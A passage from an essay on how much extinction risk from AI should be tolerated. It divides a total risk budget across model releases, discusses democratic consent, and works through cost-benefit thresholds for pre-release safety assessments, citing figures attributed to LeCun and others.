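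Häggström warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's to each model separately. If every new model from every company could carry a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 49 per cent. This assumes that each release brings a new, independent risk, whereas safe experience with one model may be some evidence about the next. Still, a limit for the whole of AI development must cover all releases combined. If a 2 per cent limit were divided equally among 40 releases, each could carry a risk of about 0.05 per cent.

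He rejects the standard of consent that doctors use, under which each person can refuse, because no large project would ever go ahead if everyone it affected had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which the dangers of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. Wartime secrecy ruled that out for the Trinity test, but AI companies announce their plans in public.

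### Whether the argument from tiny probabilities is still needed

Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction does not need an argument about tiny probabilities, because ordinary caution is enough to justify an assessment and probably much more. The argument matters most to people who think the experts' estimates are far too high.

One of these is Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI. Engels and colleagues describe his estimate only as negligibly small, but a figure of under 0.01 per cent circulates under his name. If that figure is accurate, it is only an upper bound, and his actual estimate could be far lower. The upper bound is about 30 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton and amounts to 820,000 expected deaths. A risk anywhere near it would not be negligible by the standard that supposedly governed the Trinity test.

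Delaying or abandoning an AI system could also sacrifice much larger benefits than delaying or abandoning a collider. Suppose the technology is worth $10 trillion, and assessing it means a three-month delay and a 1 per cent chance of abandoning it because of a false alarm. The delay costs $75 billion at 3 per cent interest, and false alarms cost $100 billion on average. If we value each life at $13 million and the assessment has an even chance of preventing a real catastrophe, it is worth the total cost of $175 billion when the risk is above about 1 in 300,000. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should therefore support it. But if the assessment has only a 1 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold rises to about 1 in 6,000, and the same sceptic could reasonably refuse the delay but still support cheaper checks that don't cause one.

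The argument also applies to people who accept that AI in general could be dangerous. A researcher may fear superintelligence and still think that the model her company plans to train next month has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished the danger of AI from the danger of running Eurisko. Developers decide on one model at a time, and for many models the probability may be so small that somebody will propose skipping the assessment.
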